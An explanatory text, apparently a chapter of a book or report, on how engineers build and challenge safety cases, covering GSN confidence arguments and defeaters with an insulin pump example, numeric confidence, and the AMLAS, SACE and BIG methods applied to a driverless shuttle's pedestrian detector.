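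The main example is a hypothetical insulin pump, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adapts for Version 3 of the standard. The top goal is "Insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use", and the strategy is to argue over the credible hazards. Four contexts supply the pump's design documents, the hazard list, the types of patient and place of use, and the meanings of "adequately safe" and "routine use".

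The Working Group asks two questions about the design documents and gives each its own assurance claim point, drawn as a square. The square on the context itself concerns whether the documents are trustworthy. One possible deficit is that the word processor has corrupted the text. The confidence argument against this is that nobody has reported such a fault, and that tests on the finished pump would probably reveal an error in its documents. The square on the link concerns whether the documents are appropriate, since a patient might have altered the pump. The argument against this is that patients are generally responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

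Testing the finished pump is a good reply because its results don't depend on the documents. "No reports" is weaker, since it may only mean that nobody looked or that patients kept quiet. But the separate argument lets readers criticise these reasons, which a single large diagram might have omitted or made hard to find.

A more worrying doubt appears lower in the 2011 version. One context defines a commanded infusion as insulin delivered when and in the amounts the patient requests. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so Hawkins and colleagues ask whether a dose ordered by an attacker counts as commanded, a question an engineer reading the definition could easily miss. If the definition does not settle this, the attack could be left out of both branches of the argument, the one for commanded infusions and the one for uncommanded infusions.

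Recording confidence this way requires extra writing. In the standard's version, one goal, one strategy and four contexts need nine assurance claim points, and each should lead to its own argument. Those arguments contain further assertions, and in principle someone could ask for confidence in them too. Hawkins and colleagues stop when no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence is positive, though this doesn't establish that it is strong enough. For large systems, they accept that authors may have to concentrate on the assertions that matter most for reducing risk.

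Separation can also hide a shared weakness. If two strands of a safety argument rely on the same faulty test equipment, each may still have a convincing confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues want the overall confidence argument to include a check for such common causes. They report that, in their preliminary experience, the approach produced clearer arguments and a smaller core argument, but they give no measurements.

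### Drawing a challenge

Confidence arguments support the safety case, but version 3 of the standard also lets an author or reviewer challenge it on the diagram, using what the Working Group calls the dialectic extension. A challenge is a dashed arrow from a goal or solution to the element or link being disputed. If the challenge succeeds, a cross marks its target as defeated. A challenge can itself be challenged, and if the second challenge succeeds, the original target may be restored.

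"Defeater" is the general term for a reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning, whether or not the doubt turns out to be justified. The Working Group warns that a defeater must be attached to the right part of the argument, because evidence can be sound and still not support the claim above it. In that case the defeater should challenge the link between the evidence and the claim rather than the evidence itself.

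*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* gives a simple example, again an insulin infusion pump. The pump's hazard log lists hypoglycaemia (blood sugar too low), hyperglycaemia (blood sugar too high) and infection. The top goal is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", which a context defines as every hazard being as low as reasonably practicable. Three goals support it, one for each hazard.

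A challenger then produces records from earlier pumps, which show that some patients had allergic reactions to the materials. The records go on the diagram as a solution with a dashed arrow to the hazard log. The consequences are as follows:

1. The log is incomplete, so the context that cites it as the list of hazards is defeated.
2. The three goals about blood sugar and infection are unaffected, and their evidence is as good as before.
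3. The strategy covers only the logged hazards, so it no longer covers everything that "adequately safe" requires.
4. The top goal loses its support. It may still be true, because the new pump may use harmless materials, but this argument does not show it.

The author cannot honestly reject the records, so the remedy is to add allergic reaction to the log and write a fourth goal claiming that its risk is controlled. This removes the objection to the log, but the top goal is supported again only when there is evidence for the fourth. Getting that evidence might mean testing the materials or choosing different ones.

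In a larger argument, it can be harder to decide how far a defeat spreads, and the Working Group leaves this to expert judgement. In one of its examples, a challenge defeats one of the three goals that support a top goal. The Working Group judges that the top goal is weaker but still valid, as it might be if the defeated goal concerned field experience and the other two concerned the product and the process used to build it.

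This is hard to reconcile with the standard's rule that a goal needs all the support drawn beneath it. The experts may be right that two goals are enough, but that is a new argument, and the author should redraw it without the defeated goal and explain why the remaining two suffice. Otherwise, a project could call any goal it needs to keep "weakened but still valid".

A cross may also mean different things in different organisations, so a reader needs to know which process the project used. In the Working Group's example process, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, until somebody answers it. The Working Group also allows a process in which people investigate the doubt before deciding whether it defeats the target. A finished safety case may contain open defeaters if the developers have decided to accept the remaining doubt.

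### Assurance 2.0

GSN allows an author to draw defeaters but does not require anyone to look for them. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby set out a more demanding approach in a 2020 paper, *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto*. Their approach builds mainly on Claims Argument Evidence and adopts Rushby's requirement that arguments be indefeasible.

Nobody can check every fact that might overturn an argument, so the developers search for defeaters and record what they find. Anyone who doubts part of the case can add the doubt as a defeater, even before knowing whether it is justified. The developers then investigate it with a separate argument and evidence. If they refute it, they keep the defeater and its refutation on record so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer. If they cannot refute it, they have to change the system or the case, or openly accept it as a residual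 doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable.

The approach is also stricter about reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive as far as possible, with a side-claim stating the conditions under which it is valid. For the shutdown system, the side-claim would be that the two lanes and the listed connections are the only parts whose failure could stop the valve from closing. Having to write this down gives an engineer a good chance of remembering the switch.

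Confirmation bias can also affect evidence, so Assurance 2.0 involves checking whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. Suppose a safe lane passes a test 99% of the time and an unsafe lane passes it 90% of the time. A pass is the result the developer hoped for, but it is weak evidence that the lane is safe. If the lane was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, a pass raises the chance that it is safe from 50% to about 52%. If unsafe lanes passed only 1% of the time, a pass would raise it to 99%.

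The method still relies on somebody thinking of the right defeater. A team that has never talked to the mechanics at Kinloss may search sincerely and still miss a leaking fuel coupling. Keeping every doubt on record could also produce the kind of enormous document that Haddon-Cave criticised, unless the software lets readers hide the parts that do not matter to them.

### Putting numbers on confidence

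If confidence comes in degrees, it is natural to want a number for it. The calculation can be discouraging. Suppose a top goal needs five subclaims, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts about them are independent, confidence that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The doubts may not be independent. In the worst case they never overlap, so that whenever one subclaim is false the other four are true. Each then takes its own 5% from the total, leaving

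1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

In the best case, all five subclaims are false in exactly the same circumstances, for example because they depend on one test rig, and confidence stays at 0.95. A common cause helps here because the argument needs every one of its subclaims. Engineers usually worry about common causes because they can defeat two protections at once, as in the shutdown system, which works if either lane works.

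The worst case is only slightly below the independent one, so it is a useful safe estimate when nobody knows how the doubts are related. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top goal however the doubts are related, reviewers need 99% confidence in each of the five subclaims. With 50 subclaims at 99%, the guaranteed confidence falls to 50%, and independence would raise it only to about 61%. These figures assume that the subclaims are enough to establish the top goal, and any doubt about that would lower them further.

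A figure of 0.77 means that the reviewers are 77% confident in the claim, not that the system has a 23% chance of an accident. For example, the claim might be that a shutdown system fails at most once in a million demands. If that claim is false, the true rate might be twice in a million or once in ten.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to combine confidence. Bayesian networks let an analyst state how the truth of one claim affects the probability of another. Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory record belief, disbelief and ignorance separately, which distinguishes a claim nobody has studied from one with equally strong evidence for and against it. Some proposed methods recalculate confidence while a system operates. Habli and colleagues note that researchers were already trying Bayesian networks in the 1990s, so there has been time to find out whether they work.

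Patrick Graydon, who had helped to develop assurance claim points, and Michael Holloway examined such techniques in a 2017 paper for the journal *Safety Science*. They found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by ordinary safety engineers. Proponents usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer, not a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and showed that the techniques could also produce implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

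Averaging confidence across hazards can give a bad answer. Suppose reviewers are 99% confident that engineers have controlled each of four hazards, but only 10% confident about a fifth. The average is 81%. But the system is safe only if all five are controlled, and confidence in that is less than 10% if the hazards are treated as independent. The average would be dangerously misleading for an aircraft with one neglected fire hazard.

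Bloomfield and Rushby defend a limited use of numbers. They would first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters, and only then estimate confidence. In their view, earlier methods had problems partly because they used one number to measure both the quality of the reasoning and the strength of the evidence. After these checks, a rough figure can help a team see where more evidence would help most, or decide how much evidence is enough for a less critical system. Supporters of numbers can also point out that a reviewer who says "I'm fairly confident" is also making a judgement, and nobody can check it for consistency.

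This answers part of the criticism, because it would stop a high average from hiding a missing argument. It would not show that engineers' estimates of 95% or 99% are accurate, which Graydon and Holloway wanted someone to test. Hawkins and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that confidence can be quantified, but say that unless the evidence is purely statistical, engineers must first reason in words about where the uncertainty comes from. They leave quantification to people who think it will add something.

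### Changing the process

By 2020, safety researchers had developed many ways to record doubt but knew little about how practitioners used them. Habli and colleagues warned that the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy". Researchers kept producing methods and tools for simplified versions of industry's problems, while firms rarely published their experience of using these methods and tools. Few reports described engineers reusing argument patterns, especially between organisations, and it was unclear how widely engineers had adopted modular safety cases.

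Habli and colleagues want to go beyond asking whether safety cases work and find out whether they are a better use of money and effort than the alternatives, in which circumstances, and why. One possible reason is that writing the argument helps engineers understand their system better. If so, software that writes the argument for them might save time but remove that benefit.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study to test such ideas. It would compare a GSN safety case for aircraft software with a detailed hazard log and with the documents aviation guidelines already require. Researchers would look first for a better understanding of how the software could contribute to hazards, then for fewer safety incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but reduce incidents for software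 that taxis an unmanned aircraft. They admit the study would be expensive and industry might not pay for it.

Richard Hawkins, one of the three, proposed a remedy in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* in 2025. He accepts that confirmation bias, late safety cases and paperwork exercises are real weaknesses of current practice. But he thinks engineers already have the notation they need and should change when and how they look for problems. His method has six stages:

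1. Develop one level of the argument about risk, using Kelly's six steps.
2. Look for significant challenges to it.
3. Decide how to address each challenge.
4. Carry out those decisions, then return to stage 1 for the next level.
5. Have people who did not write the argument review it.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the safety case when something changes.

Hawkins has authors pause after each level of the argument and look for weaknesses in its claims while they are still proposals, before building on them. This is the main difference from ordinary practice, in which reviewers usually look for weaknesses once the argument is finished. Some levels may have no significant weaknesses, and he tells authors not to fill the diagram with trivial objections.

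For the infusion pump, the log's missing allergy hazard is one of five challenges to the first level. The other four need different responses:

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about who wrote the document and how the firm reviews and controls it |
| Users may modify the pump | A rebuttal, based on tests before release showing that it is tamper-proof |
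| Users may not follow the guide | An operational argument about instructions, training and independent audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete in other ways | A confidence argument about how the team looked for hazards, and a system for reporting new ones |

The response to tampering is stronger than the standard's appeal to responsible patients, because it rests on tests of the pump. The response about the user guide needs evidence that will not exist until patients have the pump, such as audit reports. Hawkins marks this point in the argument with an operational claim point, which works like an assurance claim point but leads to an argument about how people use and maintain the system. Hawkins, Jane Fenn and Mark Nicholson had introduced this mark in 2024, so his claim that nobody needs new notation depends partly on recent additions by him and others.

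Hawkins would keep a record of challenges after the team has answered them, because it shows readers that somebody looked for problems. Software could hide the challenges until the reader asks for them, or show them in a separate view, so that they don't overwhelm the main argument. This is a sensible compromise, although a hurried official at a PowerPoint session would probably look only at the version without the challenges.

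The method's other weakness is that the people most prone to confirmation bias must raise the first round of challenges and decide which are significant. Independent review is meant to catch what they miss, and Hawkins values reviewers who bring evidence from elsewhere, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. Haddon-Cave's recommendation to give operators and maintainers a major role would help here, because a mechanic who mops up leaking fuel every week can question a claim that leaks are under control without knowing a special notation.

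Hawkins presents the pump as a simple illustration and has not yet shown that the method works better than existing practice. He plans to apply the method to more complex and complete systems, and to have safety case developers who did not help create it assess whether they can use it.

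## How the safety of autonomous systems and learned components is argued

Hawkins's infusion pump has a written design, and a nurse or patient can step in when something looks wrong. Engineers now also have to argue the safety of autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control. Many of these systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. For example, a driverless shuttle bus may use a neural network to detect pedestrians.

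### What changes when nobody is in control

Designers of conventional systems leave a great deal to the people who operate them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. Hospital procedure tells nurses to have a written prescription before they start an infusion. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, nurses may start the drug on the understanding that the prescription will follow. This flexibility comes from the nurses and isn't written into the procedure. If the hospital automated the task with software that required an electronic prescription first, the software would comply with the procedure but might delay urgent treatment.

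Unusual situations are common in open environments such as city streets. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional systems often rely on the operator to handle these situations. Without an operator, the system itself has to respond safely, so engineers must analyse its surroundings more systematically than they would for a vehicle with a driver. They cannot analyse every situation, because a street can produce too many combinations of events to list.

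Learned components add another difficulty. Engineers verify ordinary braking software against a written specification, but nobody can write a complete one for recognising a pedestrian in an image, which is largely why developers train a network on examples. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend the component to do and the requirements they manage to write down. Developers often use the training data in place of the missing requirements, but accidents are rare, so the data probably contain very few examples of the situations that matter most for safety.

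A regulator can prescribe evidence when experience has shown how much is enough, but there is little such experience with learned components. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics, but a detector can miss a pedestrian when nothing has broken. Newer standards cover more of the problem, with ISO 21448 addressing the limits of what a working system can perceive or decide and ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, addressing AI in road vehicles. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, still think developers of the newest driving software will find it difficult to rely on standards alone, because there are few validated standards for that software.

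For autonomous systems and learned components, an explicit argument has an advantage over a checklist because the developer has to state why a particular set of tests is enough, and a reviewer can dispute the reason. If nobody knows how many test images are enough, the argument can't settle the number and can only show reviewers that it is a guess. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes NASA researchers who considered an assurance case the most suitable way to set out arguments and evidence for increasingly autonomous systems. It also notes that the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases, so the preference was not universal.

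### Four criteria from 2003

York researchers took up the problem more than two decades ago. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly set out four criteria for a neural network in a safety-critical role, at a time when engineers mostly limited such networks to giving advice. They wrote the criteria as goals in GSN:

- *Correct mapping.* The network has learned the relationship between inputs and outputs that its designers intended.
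- *Predictable and repeatable behaviour.* The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can tell in advance how the network will behave across its range of inputs.
- *Tolerance of faulty inputs.* A bad reading, for example from a failed sensor, does not make the network behave unsafely.
- *No hazardous outputs.* The network never produces an output that the safety analysis has identified as dangerous.

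These criteria suit a network that controls something simple. If a network sets a fuel valve and engineers know that opening it beyond 80% is dangerous, they can add a limiter that blocks any higher value. The criteria are harder to apply to a pedestrian detector, because none of its outputs is dangerous in itself. The output "nobody is there" is correct on an empty road but could be fatal if someone is in the way. To check the last criterion, engineers therefore have to look beyond the network, at what is in front of the vehicle and what the vehicle will do with the output.

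### AMLAS: arguing for a learned component

AMLAS, which York published in February 2021, starts from the hazards of the whole system. It has six stages, and developers may repeat any of them when a later stage reveals a problem. At the end of each stage, developers fill in an argument pattern in GSN. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, the whole process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

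| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers gave it, in a defined environment | The arguments from the later stages |
| Requirements | The requirements for the learned model are a valid translation of those for the component | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | The data for training, testing and verification are sufficient | Checks of the data against written requirements, and a log of how the team produced them |
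| Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Internal test results and a log of design decisions |
| Verification | The model meets each of its safety requirements on data that the developers have not seen | Independent tests, mathematical proofs or both |
| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system and in operation | Integration tests, and a log of the errors the system has to tolerate |

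The scoping argument assumes that the system's engineers gave the component the right requirements. Under AMLAS, they justify this assumption in the safety case for the whole system. For example, they may be able to set less demanding requirements for a pedestrian detector if the vehicle has another way of detecting people.

In the requirements stage, developers translate a statement about the world into numbers they can measure on a model. They always need requirements for performance and robustness. Performance is how often the output is right, or how close it is to right. Robustness is whether the model still performs well when its inputs differ from its training data, such as when a road has flooded or a sensor is failing. Counting errors is not enough, because some are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading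 it as 70.

The data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness quickly becomes impractical. In one AMLAS example, a model has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That gives

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations, even with only one image of each. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical data sets will have gaps, but the developers have to find the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

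The balance and accuracy of the data can be just as troublesome. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure using records of which 93.6% came from men, though hospitals would use it for women too. A reported error rate also depends partly on who labelled the images. In a study of retinal disease, one model made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

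During the learning stage, developers usually train several models and choose among them. They hold back some data to check that a model generalizes beyond its training examples. They also record why they chose the type of model and its settings.

In AMLAS, the main argument runs from the safety requirements to the verification results. AMLAS uses the data and learning arguments as confidence arguments, attached at assurance claim points. This is the right place for them, because good data cannot show that a model is safe.

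Verifiers who are independent of the developers look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep their data secret because developers who saw a failure could train the model to handle that one image without fixing the general weakness. Mathematical proof can cover more cases than testing, but sometimes they are not the relevant ones. For example, a proof that a model's answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how it will perform in rain.

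In the deployment stage, engineers assume the model will sometimes be wrong and design the system to cope with its errors. They also need runtime monitors to check that the conditions they assumed still hold.

The AMLAS patterns leave several difficult claims without a complete argument. A developer has to show that the test equipment represents the real vehicle or, when relying on proof, that the mathematical model represents the trained one. The developer also needs an argument from outside the patterns that the component will keep meeting its requirements in operation. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before release, so it offers less help with systems that learn while in use. Hawkins and colleagues published it before the case studies they planned to validate it with.

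### SACE: arguing for the whole system

York's SACE method covers the wider argument on which AMLAS depends. Version 1 appeared in July 2022, and version 1.1, in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. SACE has eight stages:

1. Define the conditions in which the system will operate.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Specify how the system must behave to be safe in them.
4. Turn this into safety requirements for each part of the system.
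5. Justify the design.
6. Deal with hazardous failures that the design itself could introduce.
7. Make sure the system stays safe outside its intended conditions.
8. Verify the system.

The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two goals support it, one for operation inside the operational design domain and one for operation outside it. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, that engineers designed the system to operate in. SACE calls the same idea the "operational domain model" in any industry.

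Choosing how much detail to put in this description is difficult. If engineers list only "walls" for an office, they may forget that a robot's laser sensor can miss glass ones. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues want children and adults listed separately, because the difference affects safety. But each added detail multiplies the combinations engineers must analyse.

To find hazardous scenarios, engineers take each decision the system has to make, compare what is really there with what the software has detected, and work through the options. If a robot's software has detected an object in its path, the robot can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop. Carrying on leads to a collision, slowing down leads to a gentler one, and stopping may block the corridor. If the software has not detected the object, nothing prompts the robot to go round it. The same analysis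 reveals hazards from false alarms. Stopping is not always safe, because a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there could be hit from behind.

Many of SACE's argument patterns are also confidence arguments. One supports the claim that the engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios, which the fuel-software pattern in York's earlier catalogue assumed. The evidence includes the analysis of decisions, and an independent review or a simulation may support it. This is better than an assumption, but Hawkins and colleagues accept that some scenarios inside the operational design domain will remain unidentified, so they also want systems that can adapt safely to events nobody planned for.

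SACE covers work before deployment and treats one autonomous system at a time. It does not deal in detail with fleets of cooperating vehicles. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE's principles to trains still at the concept stage, so designers can judge whether a safe system looks feasible before they spend much money.

### How the BIG argument connects them

Hawkins and colleagues also assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. They leave out the ethical and legal questions behind that definition, although these may be the most disputed part of the safety case. People may not accept the same risk from a driverless shuttle as from one with a driver, and the shuttle could injure people other than the passengers who benefit from it.

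The BIG argument puts these questions at the top. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and it is a GSN pattern that joins four argument modules:

| Module | What it argues | Where its patterns come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared | PRAISE, an earlier York method |
| System safety | The system is safe in its physical and social setting | SACE |
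| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets its safety requirements | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | The developers have controlled the dangerous capabilities of a model with many uses | Early templates from several research groups |

The ethics module needs support from at least one system safety module, which needs support from a module for each AI model in the system. If developers build a purpose-specific model on top of a general-purpose one, an optional link connects the two.

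One goal in the ethics module is that no group bears only the risks of the system. For the shuttle, this includes pedestrians who never ride in it. The operator might argue that these pedestrians benefit from having fewer cars in the street, and would then need evidence that there are fewer cars. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

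The links between system and model are easier to follow in the example of a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control it, the service must detect 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area, place each within 200 metres and report it within three hours of its start. The other hazard is that firefighters go to a fire that does not exist. False alarms must average no more than 52 a month, the rate of an existing alert service.

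The developers can test the 95% figure on images, but improving the network could not guarantee the three-hour limit. If the satellite passed over a forest only every 12 hours, it would report many fires too late however good the network was. A safety case that covered only the model would leave out this delay.

The general-purpose module is the least developed. Its evidence comes from independent audits, tests of dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, because harm also requires a user and a setting. This is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but it seems less reassuring for one that can run programs and send messages. Habli and colleagues could reply that those tools make the model part of a system, which needs its own system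 safety argument.

### A pedestrian detector in a driverless shuttle

SACE's shuttle bus and several pedestrian examples in AMLAS can be combined into one argument. Suppose the shuttle follows a fixed route through a town centre in daylight. In SACE's format, a hazardous scenario has an operating situation, a state of the environment and a decision:

- the shuttle is approaching a crossing;
- a child is on the crossing;
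- the shuttle maintains its speed.

A missed detection is one possible cause. The software might also detect the child and still choose to continue, and a better detector would not prevent that.

The shuttle needs time to stop. If it travels at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h), takes one second to react and brakes gently enough for standing passengers, at 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

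8 × 1 + 8² / (2 × 2) = 24 metres

AMLAS has an example of a detector that must identify people on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the vehicle is 50 metres away. This would leave the shuttle 26 metres to spare, or a little over three seconds at full speed. The argument then has these levels:

| Level | Claim | Evidence | What the step to the next claim up depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
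| Vehicle | The shuttle stops for anyone on or near the crossing | Simulations and track tests | A complete list of hazardous scenarios |
| Detector | From 50 metres, it identifies everyone on or near the crossing, in the right place | Tests of the detector in the shuttle | Planning and braking that respond correctly |
| Model | In single frames, it detects at least 93% of people and places them within five pixels | Tests on images the developers have not seen | **Weakest inference:** single-frame results that predict whether the shuttle detects a person in time |
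| Data, as a confidence argument | The images represent the route's crossings, light and people | Checks of the data | No important difference that the team failed to check |

The 93% and the five pixels come from AMLAS, where the 93% is a requirement for "accuracy". If nobody appears in 95% of the frames, a detector that always reports an empty road is 95% accurate, so the requirement has to set a minimum share of people detected and a separate limit on false alarms.

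Even then, the average could hide the people most at risk. Suppose children make up 5% of the people in the test images. A detector that found 98% of adults and no children at all would find

0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%

of people, and would pass. Separate requirements for adults and children would solve this, which is a good reason to list them separately in the operational design domain.

The five-pixel limit is also less strict than it looks. Imagine a camera two metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At 50 metres, five pixels sideways is only 25 centimetres. But if the software estimates distance from where a person's feet appear in the image, it calculates

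distance = 1,000 × 2 / y

where y is the number of pixels between the feet and the horizon. At 50 metres, y is 40. An error of five pixels could make it 35, which would put the person 57 metres away and perhaps beyond the crossing. The engineers should therefore set the limit in metres along the road, or measure distance with another sensor.

The team might take its data from JAAD, a public set of labelled pedestrian videos that AMLAS gives as an example. JAAD covers many poses but a limited range of crossings, so the team would have to explain why those crossings are similar enough to the ones on the route. The team also needs a rule for labelling people who are partly hidden. AMLAS suggests recording the part of the person nearest the road, which is sensible because the shuttle would reach that part first. Nobody can safely film children running in front of moving vehicles, so some of the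 images would probably have to come from simulation, and the team would have to argue that the simulation is realistic enough.

The weakest inference is still the step from single frames to a person detected in time. AMLAS suggests taking the majority result from a series of frames. If the detector misses 7% of people in each frame and the shuttle uses five frames, it overlooks a person only when at least three frames miss them. The chance of that is about 0.3% (one in 325) if the misses are independent, but it stays at 7% (one in 14) if the same people are missed in every frame.

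The second figure may well be closer to the truth, because successive frames are nearly identical. Low sun or an unusual coat that hides a child in one frame will probably hide the child in the next. If the engineers treated the frames as independent, they would repeat the mistake of treating two lanes with a shared power supply as independent. This is an undercutting challenge, because the test results themselves could be sound.

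The engineers could strengthen the inference by testing whole approaches to a crossing and counting the people whom the shuttle had still not detected at 24 metres. This would measure missed people directly, without assuming anything about separate frames, but it would require many more recordings. A second kind of sensor with different weaknesses would also help. AMLAS suggests that the system remember people who briefly disappear from view, but this helps only after the shuttle has detected them once.

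In the AMLAS example, a self-driving car monitors the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. A driverless shuttle has nobody to take over, so its engineers need SACE's argument for operation outside the intended conditions. They have to show that the shuttle detects the fading light early enough and can reach a safe place to stop. Monitoring the pedestrian detector is harder than monitoring the light, because nothing on board records a missed pedestrian unless another sensor has detected that person.

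### Research on robots and self-driving vehicles

Part of the shuttle's behaviour comes from ordinary control software, such as the rule to brake when the detector reports a person. Engineers can specify this software exactly, so mathematical proof is more useful here than for the detector. They usually produce proofs separately and cite the results in the assurance case. If the software changes and nobody repeats the proof, the case still cites evidence about the old version. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) try to make such proofs part of the assurance case.

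Their method has four steps:

1. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English, using templates.
2. Software converts the requirement into a mathematical statement.
3. A suitable tool checks the statement against a model of the robot's software. FDR explores possible sequences of events, PRISM calculates probabilities and Isabelle helps to construct proofs.
4. Software adds the result to the assurance case as evidence.

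The models are in RoboChart, a language for robot software whose diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning. The update can be fully automatic when only the design changes, but somebody has to rewrite any changed requirement in the restricted English. Yan and colleagues applied the method to an unscrewing robot that adapts to new types of screw, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a battery-powered mail robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire. They conclude from these case studies that the method is applicable and effective. *ACCESS* (2024) had already used RoboChart proofs in an assurance case for an underwater vehicle.

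The variety of the four systems is good evidence that the method is not limited to one kind of robot, but the proofs are about models of software. A proof could correctly show that the modelled mail robot always returns to its charger before its battery runs out, yet the real robot would still stop in a corridor if its battery aged and drained faster than the model allows. Similarly, a proof that the shuttle's software brakes for every reported pedestrian would not cover pedestrians the perception system fails to report, so an AMLAS argument would have to address them.

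Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, address a different problem. They want to know whether an assurance case for a self-driving vehicle has left anything out. They build on Assurance 2.0, which they think lacks a standard way to divide up the argument. Their framework divides it in three tiers:

- the phase of work, which may be requirements, verification and validation, or the period after deployment;
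- the steps within that phase;
- six factors that could affect each step, namely people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

The six factors come from quality control in factories. For the image-labelling step, an engineer might ask who trained the labellers ("people") and how often they disagree ("measurement"). Engineers enter their answers in spreadsheets, from which software draws the diagrams.

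The framework is intended for vehicles with end-to-end AI, in which a learned system covers the whole task from sensor data to driving. This makes the shuttle argument difficult to apply, because such a vehicle may have no separate pedestrian detector for engineers to set a requirement on. They might have to argue from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, or train the network to report pedestrians as an extra output and then show that its driving depends on that output. Chen and colleagues also criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work, requiring evidence that is expensive to produce and concentrating on the period before deployment.

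The paper describes its framework as producing a complete set of safety arguments, which is too strong a claim. The tiers make it harder to forget an entire topic, such as the competence of the labellers, but they cannot ensure that somebody working on "environment" thinks of low sun at a particular crossing.

Case studies like these show that a method can be applied to a realistic system, at least by the people who devised it. It is much harder to show that the method helps competent engineers find dangerous mistakes they would otherwise miss. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same shuttle and a safety case with known faults, such as training data that includes no children and a calculation that treats successive frames as independent. Some teams would use AMLAS and SACE, others their normal process, and the researchers would count the faults each team found.

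## How developers and regulators of autonomous systems use safety cases

Regulators have begun to require safety cases before researchers have tested methods such as AMLAS and SACE. In 2026, California and a United Nations forum adopted rules requiring manufacturers of driverless vehicles to prepare a safety case. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before developers continue training their most capable AI models. These rules and proposals mostly let developers choose the notation, so GSN is one option among several.

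### Industry standards

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety organisation, developed it with Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the principles, tools and methods for building and evaluating a safety argument. This edition added self-driving trucks to the standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

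Developers have to work through lists of "prompt elements", topics that a safety case may need to address, such as physical damage to the vehicle's sensors. The scope clause in GlobalSpec's listing of *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) says that these lists are not exhaustive and that design teams should add whatever matters for their own vehicle and operational design domain. The clause also describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a developer who has answered every prompt may still have missed a hazard.

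UL 4600 prescribes no particular sensors or software and sets no maximum crash rate. In an announcement from UL, Koopman says the safety case approach helps to ensure safety "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". If the standard had required a laser sensor on every car, a developer with a better alternative would have had to wait for the next edition. Because the standard leaves these choices open, two vehicles could both conform to it and pose quite different risks.

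The developer can present the argument in GSN, another notation or structured text. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes two reviews. An assessor mainly audits the safety case for completeness and traceability, and experts from the development team examine its technical substance in a self-assessment. The weakness of this arrangement is that the people most likely to find a technical error work for the company that wants to sell the vehicle.

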